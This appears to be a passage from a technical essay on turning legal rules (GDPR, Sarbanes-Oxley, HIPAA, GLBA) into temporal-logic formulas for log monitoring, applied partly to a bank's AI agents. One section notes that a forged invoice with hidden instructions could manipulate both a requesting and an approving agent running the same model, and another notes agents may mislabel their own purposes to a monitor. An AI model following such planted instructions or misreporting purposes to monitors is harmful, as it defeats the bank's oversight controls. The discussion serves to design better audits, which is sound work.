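Basin gives "must be securely stored" as an example of a requirement that someone has to make precise before formalizing it. A company could interpret this as storing customer data only in one named, encrypted database, and then check every write to other databases. Klaedtke notes that even the seemingly exact rule that data must be deleted within 30 days requires someone to decide which system events count as deletion.

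Nokia's rules for a project that collected data from mobile phones had no such gap. One rule required that data deleted from the database db2 also be deleted from db3 within 60 seconds. Another allowed only the account script2 to delete data from db2. Klaedtke reports that monitoring the project's logs revealed attempts at unauthorized actions, bugs in scripts, and violations from testing and debugging. He concludes that monitoring is useful even when a company is committed to following its own policies. A later audit of access controls at Google applied the method to much larger logs.

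The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, but largely leaves the design of those controls to the companies. An auditor would therefore formalize a company's own rules, such as separation of duty for payments, more than the text of the Act. Basin and colleagues cite the Act as a reason for monitoring, but their six policies are general fraud checks. Klaedtke also lists the Act among the policies of interest but doesn't formalize any of its provisions.

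A company that writes its own rules can pass every check by choosing weak controls, so passing does not show that it obeyed the law. It could also loosen a rule after a violation. An auditor should therefore keep dated versions of the formulas and check each event against the version in force when it occurred.

### Two agents running the same model

Suppose the bank uses one AI agent to request payments to suppliers and another to approve them. Both run the same language model under different account names. The log satisfies the payment rule because the two values of u differ. But the bank has separated the duties only if the second agent would catch the first agent's mistakes.

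Two people provide some protection because they often make different mistakes, and because a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. If two reviewers each miss 5% of forged invoices and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both, but if they always miss the same invoices, 5% still get through. Two copies of a model are likely to share many weaknesses, so an invoice with hidden instructions that manipulate the requesting agent may manipulate the approving agent too.

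The two agents could arguably count as two people, because the approving agent may have different instructions and better information. If it can compare the invoice with the original order and a delivery record, it may catch a mistake that the requesting agent could not have noticed. The bank can test this by giving both agents the same forged invoices and measuring how many get past both. Without such evidence, an auditor should count the two agents as one person.

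A formula can apply this stricter standard if the log records which model each agent runs. With runs(u, m) for "agent u runs model m", the rule is

```
ALWAYS FORALL u, t, m.
  (approve(u, t) AND runs(u, m)) IMPLIES
  NOT ONCE EXISTS v. (request(v, t) AND runs(v, m))
```

The result depends on how the bank names its models. If m includes the version number, two versions of one model count as different models, although they may share most of their weaknesses. Using the model family's name for m would be safer.

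An employee who can instruct both agents can get a payment requested and approved without anyone else, even if the agents run on different models. The bank can check for this with a second formula that replaces runs(u, m) with controls(h, u), meaning "person h controls agent u". For this check, the log must link each agent to the people who can instruct it or change its settings.

Shared accounts can also cause false alarms. If all the bank's agents run under one account, the original payment rule reports a violation whenever one agent requests a payment and another approves it, even if the agents use different models and answer to different people. The bank needs a separate identity for each agent before any of these rules can produce useful results.

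## Matching log entries to legal events: the GDPR

A formula needs many facts that a raw log may lack, including the agent's identity. The consent rule refers to consent(alice, marketing) and share(alice, marketing). But the bank's systems are more likely to record that somebody changed setting 14 on account 4471, and that the agent called an export function with the list name spring_offer.

A mapping is the table or program that turns such entries into legal events. Here it has to look up who owns account 4471. Someone must also decide that setting 14 represents consent and that spring_offer is a marketing list. If either decision is wrong, the monitor checks an incorrect history of legal events.

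Arfelt and colleagues faced this problem when they checked an existing log from a grant-making foundation against the GDPR. They first worked out which parts of the regulation a log could help to check.

### Which articles a monitor can check

They sorted the GDPR's 99 articles into four groups, splitting some articles between groups.

| Group | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to one organization's compliance | 47, and part of Article 6 | Supervisory authorities, penalties |
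| About how an organization is run | 33 | Data protection officers, security, breach notices |
| Needing interpretation | 10, and parts of Articles 5, 7 and 13 | Children's consent, accuracy of data |
| Formalized | Parts of Articles 5, 6, 7, 13, 15, 17, 18 and 21 | Lawful processing, access, erasure |

An organization can break the rules in the second group, for example by failing to report a data breach, but Arfelt and colleagues left them out because such acts happen too rarely to need automated checks.

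The 2019 lists omit Article 9, on sensitive data such as health records. They place the right to have data corrected (Article 16) and the right to a portable copy (Article 20) in the group needing interpretation, but a 2023 formalization covers all three articles.

### Lawful use, withdrawn consent and erasure

The formulas use a signature of 15 events. Three of the formulas follow, with p for the person, c for a class of data such as "address", and i for a particular item of data:

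```
Article 6(1), lawful processing:
  use(c, i, p) IMPLIES ONCE (consent(p, c) OR legal_grounds(p, c))

Article 7(3), withdrawn consent:
  use(c, i, p) IMPLIES
  ((ONCE legal_grounds(p, c)) OR
   ((NOT revoke(p, c)) SINCE consent(p, c)))

Article 17(1), erasure:
  request_deletion(c, i, p) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] delete(c, i, p)
```

The item i matters for erasure because people may want only some of their data deleted. Arfelt and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks an airline to remove his ex-wife as an emergency contact but keep his father.

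The event legal_grounds records only that the organization claims a legal basis, so a monitor can check that a claim exists but not whether it would hold up in court. Claims also never expire under these formulas, so a contract that ended ten years ago would still justify using the customer's data.

The formulas tie consent to a class of data and not to a purpose, although Article 6(1) refers to consent for "specific purposes". If Alice consented to the bank using her address for statements, the formulas would also allow the bank to use it for marketing. The consent rule in the bank example avoids this by naming the purpose.

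The erasure formula treats every deletion request as valid because it leaves out the grounds a person needs for such a request and the exceptions in Article 17(3). The mapping must therefore produce a request_deletion event only when the organization is obliged to delete the data, and deciding whether it is obliged requires legal judgment.

### A grant foundation's log

The log came from the Dreyer Foundation, which funds projects that develop the legal and architectural professions. Its case-management system recorded 12,151 events for 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. A caseworker screened each application, two to four reviewers assessed it, and the board made the decision. Successful applicants received payments until the grant period ended.

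No entry in the log mentions legal grounds or the deletion of data. Arfelt and colleagues supplied these events themselves, using what they knew about how the foundation worked:

| Log entry | Legal event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | Consent to use of the application | Applicants cannot submit the form without ticking a consent box |
| Review and similar steps | Use of the application | Reviewers read it |
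| Approve | Legal grounds for using the account number | The foundation now has a grant to pay |
| Payout | Use of the account number | The payment requires it |
| Retract application | Request to delete the application | The foundation has no further purpose for it |
| Notify (rejected) | Deletion of the application | The foundation is taken to delete it after telling the applicant |
| Complete | Deletion of the application and account number | No purpose remains after the last payment |
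| Round ends, and others | None | These steps process no personal data |

In application 63, for example, the entry "Application received" on January 8, 2014 becomes a consent event, and four reviews in March become uses of the application. Approval on April 16 creates legal grounds for using the account number, which the foundation used for a payment on June 26. The application was complete on May 3, 2015, and completion is mapped to deletion of both kinds of data. Every use has a legal basis and none follows the deletion, so the monitor reports no violations.

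The log does not identify applicants, so the application number stands in for the person. This works for these rules because each application has one applicant. It would fail for a person's request to see all their data, because someone who applied twice would count as two people.

Once the mapping was ready, MonPoly checked the log almost instantly. Arfelt and colleagues describe the mapping as the only significant work needed to apply their formulas to a log.

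### The 17 violations

| Rule | Violations | What happened, according to the mapped log |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful processing | 7 | The applicant submitted an account number before approval |
| Lawful processing | 1 | The foundation paid a grant with no recorded approval |
| Duty to erase | 8 | The applicant withdrew the application, but no deletion followed |
| Ban on using erased data | 1 | The last payment entered the log after the application was complete |

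None of these broke the GDPR at the time, because the log ends in 2015 and the regulation took effect in May 2018. The case study shows what a monitor can find in a real log, but it doesn't measure how well the foundation obeyed the law.

The seven violations involving early account numbers depend on one line of the mapping, under which legal grounds for using an account number begin with approval. Arfelt and colleagues reason that the foundation does not need the number before then. But Article 6(1)(b) also allows processing for steps that a person requests before entering into a contract. If a lawyer thought this covered an applicant who supplied the number early, revising the mapping to match would remove all seven violations.

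The payment without a recorded approval deserves attention under any mapping, because either the log lacks an entry or the foundation paid without a decision.

The results on erasure are harder to interpret because the mapping infers each deletion from the application's status. If the foundation had kept every completed and rejected application forever, the monitor would still have passed them. The eight withdrawn applications failed because they never reached a status that counts as deletion. Arfelt and colleagues conclude that the foundation had no process for deleting them, and call this a definite violation. Someone may have deleted them by hand without it appearing in the log, and searching the foundation's database could show whether they are still there.

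Arfelt and colleagues also report no false positives, reasoning that even a trivial breach is a breach. This holds only if their mapping of log entries to legal events is right, and they did not compare it with another expert's mapping in the case study.

The log tested few of the formulas. It has no event for withdrawing consent, so the formula for Article 7(3) could not detect any violations that the formula for Article 6(1) missed. The mapping also lacks the events needed to check access requests or the erasure of data already shared with others.

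### Two bans on using erased data

The 2019 paper contains two versions of the ban on using erased data. The first appears in its text and the second in its table of formulas:

```
use(c, i, p) IMPLIES NOT ONCE request_deletion(c, i, p)
use(c, i, p) IMPLIES NOT ONCE delete(c, i, p)
```

The first bars use after the request, the second only after the deletion. In the bank example, Alice asked for the deletion of her address on day 10, and the agent deleted it on day 45. Suppose that the agent wrote to her on day 9, that the deposit report on day 24 included her address, and that the agent wrote again on day 50 using a leftover copy:

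| Day | Use of Alice's address | No use after the request | No use after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Letter to Alice | Passes | Passes |
| 24 | Report on her deposit | Violation | Passes |
| 50 | Letter from a leftover copy | Violation | Violation |

The first version flags a report that US law requires. The second would allow the report, but also a marketing letter on day 24. If the bank never deleted the address, the second version would never flag any use of it, and only checking the separate duty to erase would reveal a problem.

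Article 17(1) does not itself ban using the data between the request and the deletion, so the second version is closer to its wording. Other rules may still forbid such use, for example if Alice has withdrawn her consent and the bank has no other legal grounds. A bank that wants to stop using data as soon as a customer objects could adopt the first version as its policy, with an exception for uses the law requires.

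The late payment at the foundation must have come from the second version. The application was successful, so the log contains no request to delete it.

Both versions also need the item identifier i so that, if Alice returned as a customer on day 60 and gave her address again, the bank could record it as a new item. With the simpler event delete(alice, address), either ban would stop the bank from ever using her address again.

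### Storage limitation and data minimization

Arfelt and colleagues wrote formulas for two principles in Article 5(1) that they could not monitor. One is storage limitation, whose formula is a liveness property because it sets no deadline for deletion.

The other, data minimization, allows an organization to collect only the data it needs. Their attempt at a formula was

```
collect(c, i, p) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY use(c, i, p)
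```

This formula also has no deadline, and it is too strict. An airline may reasonably collect an emergency contact for a long flight, use it only if there is an accident, and otherwise delete it. Adding a deadline would make the formula monitorable, but the monitor would then report a violation after every safe flight.

A deadline works better for storage. The bank could decide to delete customer records five years after an account closes, and a monitor could check that it does. A lawyer would still have to judge whether five years is longer than necessary.

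*Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) still lists data minimization as an open problem, because software cannot enforce it by observing individual runs of a system. The bank needed Alice's date of birth only if it could not have provided the same service without it, and an auditor cannot determine that from a record of what the bank did with the date.

### Building applications that report legal events

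The foundation's log was designed for managing cases, so legal events had to be inferred from it afterward. An application can instead report legal events as they happen. *Enforcing the GDPR*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, presents a system that does this for web applications. The system includes an enforcer, which is a monitor that can also suppress or cause actions.

The system attaches a unique tag to each piece of data a user enters. The programming language carries the tag to anything computed from that data. Developers label each output with a purpose, such as marketing. If a marketing output depends on Alice's address, the system reports that the output uses her address for marketing, and the enforcer can suppress the output before it leaves the system. A browser extension reports consent, and a privacy dashboard reports requests to see, correct or delete data.

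This makes the events much stronger evidence than those in the foundation's log. The system reports an erasure only after a function has searched the database for everything with the relevant tag and removed it. But the system still relies on the developers' labels, so if they label a marketing email as a service message, the enforcer checks the email against the wrong consent.

This enforcer can also delete data itself, so it can prevent a missed deadline. Hublet and colleagues offer a "zealous" formula, under which the enforcer erases data as soon as the user asks, and a "lazy" one, under which it waits for up to 30 days. They suggest the zealous version may be closer to the spirit of "without undue delay". Their formulas include neither of the 2019 bans on later use, presumably because erasure leaves no tagged data in the database to use.

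Besides adding purposes and sensitive data, the new formulas correct two errors in the 2019 versions. First, the old formulas did not check that the person named in a use event was the person from whom the organization had collected the data, so one user's consent could justify the use of another's data. The new formulas require an earlier collection event that links the person to the data.

The second error concerned the right to object to processing under Article 21(1). The 2019 formula was

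```
use(c, i, p) IMPLIES ((NOT object(p, c)) SINCE legal_grounds(p, c))
```

An organization could override an objection by claiming the same legal grounds again, because SINCE would then count from the new claim. The formula also flags every use that rests on consent alone, because such a use has no legal_grounds event. It would have flagged every review in the foundation's log.

The corrected formula bars any use after an objection to claimed legal grounds. This solves both problems but may be too strict, because the formula still forbids the use if Alice objects and later gives fresh consent.

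The enforcer records a claim of legal grounds without checking whether it is valid, and the user can then object to the claim. An application that claimed legal grounds for everything would therefore need no consent until users objected.

Hublet and colleagues estimate that 66% of the violations in a public database of GDPR fines, as of May 2023, involve articles that their system at least partly addresses. They call this a rough upper limit, since a fine may cite an article for a reason the system cannot detect, such as an unclear privacy notice. Among the articles the system cannot address, the one on security appeared in 22% of cases and the one on data minimization in 10%.

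### Errors in a specification that lawyers had checked

The formulas so far cover selected rights in simplified form. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) wanted formulas that follow the wording of the law more closely. They started from DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formalization of the GDPR at the time, which other researchers had written in a different logic. A program translated 966 of DAPRECO's formulas into MFOTL.

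They then examined the provisions that DAPRECO covers in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17. Their main example is Article 7(1), under which an organization that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. Greatly simplified, with x for an act of processing and k for a consent, the original formula and the correction are

```
(process(x) AND based_on(x, k) AND consent(k)) IMPLIES can_show(k)
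(process(x) AND based_on(x, k) AND ONCE consent(k)) IMPLIES can_show(k)
```

The original formula creates a duty only if the consent and the processing occur at the same time point. Alice consented on day 0 and the agent shared her data on day 3, so the bank would not have had to demonstrate anything. Adding ONCE to the consent condition fixes this by also counting consent given earlier.

DAPRECO's events were also undocumented, so Hublet and colleagues had to infer what they meant from how the formulas used them. DAPRECO described processing as "based on" a purpose, whereas the law refers to processing based on consent. Its consent event did not identify the organization that received the consent. Anyone mapping a real log to these events would have had to guess at such points.

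If the bank relies on a consent that Alice never gave, the corrected formula does not require the bank to demonstrate it, because ONCE consent(k) is false. The formula for lawful processing would have to catch this case.

Legal experts had approved the original version of Article 7(1) during an earlier validation of DAPRECO. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the errors because nobody had documented the events for them and the logic represented time in a complicated way.

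Their own method pairs a lawyer with a programmer, who together draft the events and formulas and check them against a list of requirements. A tool can check whether an enforcer could apply the formulas. The lawyer must judge whether the formulas are an acceptable reading of the law, and both must agree that the system will report each event in its legal sense. No lawyer took part in the 2024 case study, so it did not test this collaboration, though it showed that computer scientists can find errors in an existing specification. In a separate project, Kalinowski et al. (2025) worked with a legal expert to derive 16 requirements that web software can enforce, and used them to compare three systems.

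### What an enforcer may change

An enforcer could satisfy the consent rule by creating a false consent event whenever an application tries to use someone's data. In their 2025 overview, Basin and colleagues therefore specify what the enforcer may do with each event. The enforcer may suppress the use of data and cause its deletion, but it can only observe consent.

Their formula for deletion requests shows how much can depend on when a system reports a fact:

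```
ALWAYS FORALL u. delete_request(u) IMPLIES
  EVENTUALLY[0,30d] FORALL d. (personal_data(d, u) IMPLIES delete(d))
```

The event personal_data(d, u) means d is personal data about user u. The formula requires a time point within 30 days at which the system deletes all the data listed for that user. This requirement works as intended if the system logs personal_data at every time point. But if the system logs the event only when it collects the data, a time point with no such entry satisfies the formula even though nothing has been deleted.

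The same group has tried to generate the reporting code automatically. Developers state the purpose of each function in a design model, and a tool then generates code that intercepts uses of personal data. Sixty students built the same application by hand and with the tool. The versions made with the tool were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations.

### Writing the mapping as rules

A mapping hidden in a conversion script is hard for a lawyer to inspect. *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) makes the mapping part of the specification. Lex is a language for writing laws as rules under their article and paragraph numbers, and its compiler translates these rules into MFOTL. Degelo added a second kind of file to Lex that defines a law's general events in terms of what a particular system records.

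The test case applied the EU's rule on marketing emails, in Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive, to the ticketing software Pretix. The general version of the rule refers to a customer's consent, which the file for Pretix defines as consent that the customer has given and not withdrawn. The file also states assumptions, such as that the system never sends faxes and that all customers are natural persons. Degelo had to add a consent field to Pretix and label its email function as marketing before the enforcer could receive the necessary events.

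If the compiler accepts such a file, any log that satisfies the specific version also satisfies the general one once its events are translated. But the compiler takes the definitions and assumptions as given. Degelo acknowledges that the compiler cannot check whether they preserve the meaning of the law, and that legal experts need to do so.

The published example contains an error of this kind. The email event lists the recipient first and the sender second, but the rule that turns emails into "automated communication" reads them in the opposite order. The compiler doesn't report an error because both fields hold a person. Another reversal in the consent rule happens to cancel the mistake, so the system still checks the recipient's consent. But the file's rule against marketing to anyone under 18 checks the sender's age instead of the recipient's.

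## What temporal formulas leave out of legal duties

Even if a bank maps every log entry to the right legal event, its formulas may not capture the whole duty. MFOTL describes what happened and when. Laws also determine what people may do, what they owe after a breach, and which of two conflicting rules prevails. Some of the gaps come from the logic, and others from the log or the law itself.

### Duties that survive their breach

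The bank had to report Alice's $12,000 deposit by day 21 and reported it on day 24. A bank that misses the deadline still has to file, but the reporting rule, evaluated at day 6, is false whether the bank files three days late, three years late or never.

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls a duty perdurant if it stays in force after someone breaks it. For example, an Australian telecommunications code requires phone companies to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A company that misses the deadline has broken the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. When Governatori translated the code's section on complaints into rules, he found 90 distinct duties to do something at least once within some period, of which only 5 ended when broken.

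An auditor can cover such duties by adding formulas:

```
Overdue reports:
  (NOT report(t)) SINCE[16,∞) (deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000)

Penalty rule:
  (deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000 AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,15] report(t))
  IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[16,45] pay_penalty(t)
```

The first formula is a search that lists every large deposit the bank has left unreported for more than 15 days. If the monitor received a timestamp every day, Alice's deposit would appear on days 22 and 23 and disappear on day 24. The other formula expresses an invented rule that a bank must pay a penalty within 30 days of missing the deadline, which here means by day 51.

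| What the bank does | Reporting rule | Penalty rule | Still overdue on day 51? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on day 20 | Passes | Passes, nothing to pay | No |
| Reports on day 24, pays on day 40 | Violation | Passes | No |
| Reports on day 24, never pays | Violation | Violation | No |
| Never reports, pays on day 40 | Violation | Passes | Yes |

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that temporal logic might be unsuitable for legal norms altogether. He says that people can break a norm and carry on, so a logic for norms has to cover what happens after a breach. He adds that the law sometimes accepts a remedy and then treats the conduct as lawful, though less good than full compliance. He also argues that permissions matter because they determine which prohibitions apply.

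He tests temporal logic on an invented privacy act with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal data without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal data before looking at it is a defense.
- Nobody may collect medical data unless they have permission to collect personal data.

Temporal logic has no operator for permission. Governatori uses ALWAYS NOT for a prohibition and EVENTUALLY for a permission, because the two pairs have the same structure. People may do whatever no rule prohibits, and an event eventually happens if it is not always absent. In word notation, the act becomes

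```
1. (NOT order) IMPLIES
   ((ALWAYS NOT personal) OR EVENTUALLY (personal AND EVENTUALLY destroy))
2. order IMPLIES EVENTUALLY personal
3. (ALWAYS NOT personal) IMPLIES (ALWAYS NOT medical)
4. (EVENTUALLY personal) IMPLIES (EVENTUALLY medical)
```

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical data on day 1, then destroys the personal data unread on day 2. All four formulas are true, but the medical collection is illegal because the company never had permission to collect personal data. Formula 3 should rule out the medical collection, but its left-hand side is false because the company did collect personal data. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, agreed with Governatori that the medical collection is illegal.

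Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation, since having permission to do something does not mean that one will eventually do it. They describe violations directly:

```
EVENTUALLY ((NOT order) AND
            (medical OR (personal AND NOT EVENTUALLY destroy)))
```

This formula is true of the company's conduct because the company collected medical data without an order. Alechina and colleagues give two more formulas, one for full compliance and one for conduct in which a remedy followed every breach. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three.

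Governatori had already conceded that his example rules out only one way of using temporal logic. He also noted that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation and permission. He still objects that people must work out which norms apply, and when, before they can write formulas that give the right answers.

The reply by Alechina and colleagues is enough for an audit, because a monitor only needs a formula that is true of the right logs. The remaining objection is about maintenance, since their formula tests for a court order where the act refers to a permission. If a new law let hospitals collect personal data without an order, the auditor would have to change the formula for medical data too, even though the act's section on medical data had not changed.

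Deontic logics can represent the duty itself. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes temporal deontic logics in which a duty carries over from one state to the next until someone discharges it. Governatori's own system, Regorous, uses chains of duties, in which breaking one duty activates the next. It passes a process if, in every possible run, the firm either fulfills each duty or makes up for the breach. He suggests Regorous could also replay logs for audits, but he tested it on models of business processes.

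This gap comes mostly from the choice of formulas, and it could matter more for agents than for ordinary software. Suppose a bank scores its agents by the number of violations. Under the original reporting rule, an agent that has missed a deadline gains nothing by filing late. With the list of overdue reports, the bank can reward late filing over not filing at all.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

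Suppose one rule requires the bank to delete Alice's address within 30 days of her request, and another requires it to keep the addresses of customers with open accounts. In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule defeats it, and the author can state which rule is stronger:

```
r1: request_deletion(p, address)  =>  must delete(p, address)
r2: open_account(p)               =>  must not delete(p, address)
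r2 overrides r1
```

The bank must keep Alice's address while her account is open. Without the last line, the logic would support neither duty, which would alert the auditor to the conflict. An MFOTL monitor given both duties as separate formulas would report a violation whatever the bank did.

To get the same effect in MFOTL, the auditor adds the exception to the weaker rule:

```
(request_deletion(p, address) AND NOT open_account(p))
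IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(p, address)
```

Here open_account(p) stands for a SINCE formula that is true from the opening of the account until its closure. The new formula has a flaw. If Alice closes her account a week after her request, the bank never has to delete her address, because the account was open on the day she asked. The auditor can fix this by applying the rule whenever a request is outstanding and the account is closed:

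```
(((NOT delete(p, address)) SINCE request_deletion(p, address))
 AND NOT open_account(p))
IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(p, address)
```

Exceptions to legal duties can have exceptions of their own. In *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) studied US regulations for blood banks. One sentence requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in another sentence, which exempts source plasma, a component of blood. These two sentences are easy to merge into a duty to test every donation except source plasma. But the full testing rule has six exceptions, some with further qualifications, and other rules depend on it, such as one that specifies which test kit to use. Dinesh and colleagues point out that a merged rule can be exponentially longer than the sentences it came from.

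Their alternative keeps one formula per sentence and lets a formula refer to others by number. At each time point, the program records what every applicable sentence requires or permits. A permission can never be violated, but it can cancel a duty. For a plasma donation, the program records that the bank need not test, and the testing rule, which checks for such a permission, then imposes no duty.

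They also wrote a program that translates many of these references back into ordinary conditions. It took 26 seconds to translate 12 sentences with eight references. The translation works only if applying the other rule once settles each reference, as it did in the blood-bank regulations they studied. For HIPAA, DeYoung and colleagues instead attached exceptions to their formulas by hand. They acknowledge that references avoid the need to edit an earlier clause when a later paragraph adds an exception.

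When defeasible rules conflict, someone still has to decide which one prevails. This may not be a large task, since Governatori needed only 7 such priorities among the 176 rules for the complaints section. But logic can't determine which of two duties comes first if the law doesn't specify it.

An auditor can also check the rules for problems before any agent runs. No program can find every contradiction among MFOTL rules, but *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) limits the search to logs with at most a chosen number of events. In one example, the researchers asked whether a data center could follow its own rules and still let someone read outdated health data. The search found that it could, by collecting the same data again, because the waiting period for updates did not apply to new collections. Adding a rule against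 collecting data again fixed this.

The difficulty here is mainly in writing and maintaining formulas, as the logic can express most of the results. This difficulty may be greater for an agent that handles many kinds of request than for a program with one function. Alice's agent deals with marketing, bank reports and deletions, so rules from different areas of law apply to the same log.

### A rule that refers to itself

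GLBA §6802(c) covers companies that receive customer data from a bank. Such a company may pass the data to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. In simplified form, with lawful(x, y, d) for "x may send data d to y", the definition is

```
lawful(x, y, d) holds if
  every other norm allows x to send d to y, AND
  for every bank b that sent d to x, lawful(b, y, d) holds
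```

The word "lawful" appears in its own definition. This causes no trouble if the references eventually end, but they can form a circle. Suppose Alice is a customer of two unrelated banks, A and B, which have sent each other her data. Bank A wants to send the data to C, a marketing company. Since A received the data from B, A's disclosure is lawful only if B could lawfully send the data to C. But B received the same data from A, so B's disclosure would be lawful only if A's is.

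If no other norm forbids either disclosure, the definition has two solutions, one in which both disclosures are lawful and one in which neither is. Each solution is called a fixed point because applying the definition to it changes nothing. The greatest fixed point contains the most lawful disclosures, and the least contains the fewest. DeYoung and colleagues choose the greatest, reasoning that a formula should not prohibit anything the law allows.

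With finitely many disclosures, a program can find the greatest fixed point as follows:

1. Assume that every disclosure is lawful.
2. Remove each disclosure that fails the definition under the current assumptions.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the example, neither disclosure fails, so both remain lawful. If Alice had told bank B not to share her data with C, the program would remove B's disclosure in the first round and A's in the second.

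Writing the formula also exposed two problems in the statute, one of which concerns timing. Suppose a bank sends Alice's data to a data broker on day 40, Alice opts out of disclosures to a third party, C, on day 50, and the broker sends the data to C on day 60. The bank could not lawfully have sent the data to C itself on day 60, but it might have been able to on day 45. The clause doesn't specify which day counts. DeYoung and colleagues use the day of the actual disclosure, here day 60.

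The clause also has a loophole. It applies when the broker passes the data to company D, because the broker received the data from a bank, but not when D passes it to company E, because D received it from the broker. DeYoung and colleagues propose covering all data that originated at a bank, however many companies it has passed through.

Ordinary first-order logic cannot follow chains of unlimited length. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, conjecture that MFOTL can't either, and they add an operator that can. In word notation, an auditor could define the companies that hold data from a bank like this:

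```
LET RECURSIVE has_bank_data(y, d) =
  (EXISTS b. bank(b) AND send(b, y, d)) OR
  (EXISTS x. (PREVIOUS has_bank_data(x, d)) AND send(x, y, d)) OR
  (PREVIOUS has_bank_data(y, d))
```

PREVIOUS refers to the time point just before the current one. A company has bank data if a bank has just sent it such data, if another company that already had such data has just passed some on to it, or if it already had some. Suppose a bank sends data to the broker on day 1, the broker sends it to D on day 2, and D sends it to E on day 3. The monitor adds one company to its table each day.

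Zingg and colleagues allow a definition to refer to itself only at strictly earlier time points. The monitor then uses only results it has already computed, so the definition has exactly one solution, which the monitor can find without repeated rounds. Their operator would therefore reject §6802(c) if the bank's hypothetical disclosure has to be lawful on the same day as the actual one. The restriction can also cause missed violations, because if the log puts the broker's message to D and D's message to E at the same time point, the formula above adds D but not E.

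Basin and colleagues report that VeriMon and StaticMon, another monitor from the same group, support this operator. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* describes a similar extension for DejaVu. None of these monitors can repair a law that contradicts itself. Dinesh and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires something only when that same rule does not require it, and their program leaves such a rule undetermined.

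The logic now covers much of what an auditor needs for §6802(c), but the timing question and the loophole remain in the law. Chains of disclosure are likely to matter more where agents pass data to other agents and outside services. An auditor needs the logs of every company in a chain to follow it, and a bank may have no right to see its broker's log.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose Bob asks the bank's agent for a loan, and the agent refuses. Under a secrecy rule, what the agent tells Bob must not depend on Alice's balance. The log shows the refusal, but not whether the agent would have approved the loan if Alice's balance had been higher.

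This limit applies to every monitor, whatever logic it uses, because a monitor's verdict depends only on the log. An agent that used Alice's balance and an agent that ignored it could produce identical logs, and both would then get the same verdict. The rule is a hyperproperty, which means that it applies to a set of runs and that one run alone cannot violate it. Basin and colleagues note that most security policies can be monitored on a single trace, but rules on information flow are typically hyperproperties.

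Equal treatment can take either form. A bank might require that all customers in the same category pay the same fee:

```
ALWAYS FORALL p, q, c, x, y.
  (fee(p, c, x) AND ONCE[0,30] fee(q, c, y)) IMPLIES x = y
```

A single log can violate this rule because it contains both customers. The formula would also flag a general price increase, but the auditor could make an exception for that. By contrast, a rule that the agent must treat Bob as it would have treated an otherwise identical woman is a hyperproperty. The log may contain no such woman, and two real customers usually differ in other ways.

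The best answer is for the bank to create the missing run by repeating Bob's request in a test system, changing only Alice's balance or Bob's sex, and comparing the results. It could also put both runs into one trace, label the events by run, and use an ordinary monitor to check that the outcomes match. For a conventional program with no random element, one differing pair shows that the changed fact affected the outcome. But however many pairs match, an untested case might still differ.

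Agents make this harder, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. If the agent approves one copy of Bob's request and refuses the other, the difference may be due to chance, so the bank would have to run each version many times and compare the approval rates. It would also need the same model version, instructions and tool results that the agent had on the original day.

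A stricter rule that one log can violate may be more practical. For secrecy, the bank could bar an agent from answering Bob in any session in which it has read Alice's records:

```
ALWAYS FORALL s, p, q, m.
  (reply(s, p, m) AND ONCE read_record(s, q)) IMPLIES p = q
```

This formula prohibits some harmless replies. It also does not cover other routes, such as a memory that the agent keeps between sessions, unless the log records reads from that memory. Hiding a customer's sex from the agent would not ensure equal treatment, since the agent may infer it from a name.

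### Purpose and the content of messages

A bank's AI agent emails Alice that her monthly statement is ready and adds two sentences about a new savings account. The log records one email. Whether the bank needed her consent to marketing depends on what the email contains and why the agent sent it.

A temporal formula can include a purpose as easily as an amount, but there is no reliable value for the purpose. In the formulas of DeYoung and colleagues, virtually all HIPAA clauses and half the GLBA clauses depend on purposes or beliefs. They also found that seven eighths of the HIPAA clauses and two thirds of the GLBA clauses use other conditions that the logic leaves undefined, especially conditions about the form of a message.

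The suggested remedy, using standard documents, works for conventional software, which fills a customer's name into an approved template. An agent may write each message from scratch, so approval of one message does not cover the next. A bank could restrict the agent to approved templates for legal notices, but much of the reason for using an agent is that it can converse freely.

The bank could also have the agent state a purpose with each tool call. The monitor could then read this purpose from the log, but it would come from the model being audited. An agent that mistakes marketing for customer service will probably label it as customer service. The bank would do better to take the purpose from whatever started the task, such as a customer's question or a scheduled campaign, and to have someone check a sample of the messages.

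Even a correct label may not settle the legal question. HIPAA lets a hospital give patient data to a public health authority to control disease. DeYoung and colleagues could not tell from the law whether this purpose limits only the disclosure or everything the authority later does with the data. Suppose the authority uses the data a year later to plan its budget:

| Reading of the law | What the formula must check | Later use for the budget |
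|---|---|---|
| The purpose limits the disclosure | The purpose on the day of sending | Passes, unless another rule prohibits it |
| The purpose limits the data | The purpose of every later use | Violation |

The broader reading protects patients better but can interfere with their care. DeYoung and colleagues describe a doctor who sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to list billing among the purposes. The laboratory can't bill the patient, so it doesn't complete the analysis.

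### Open standards

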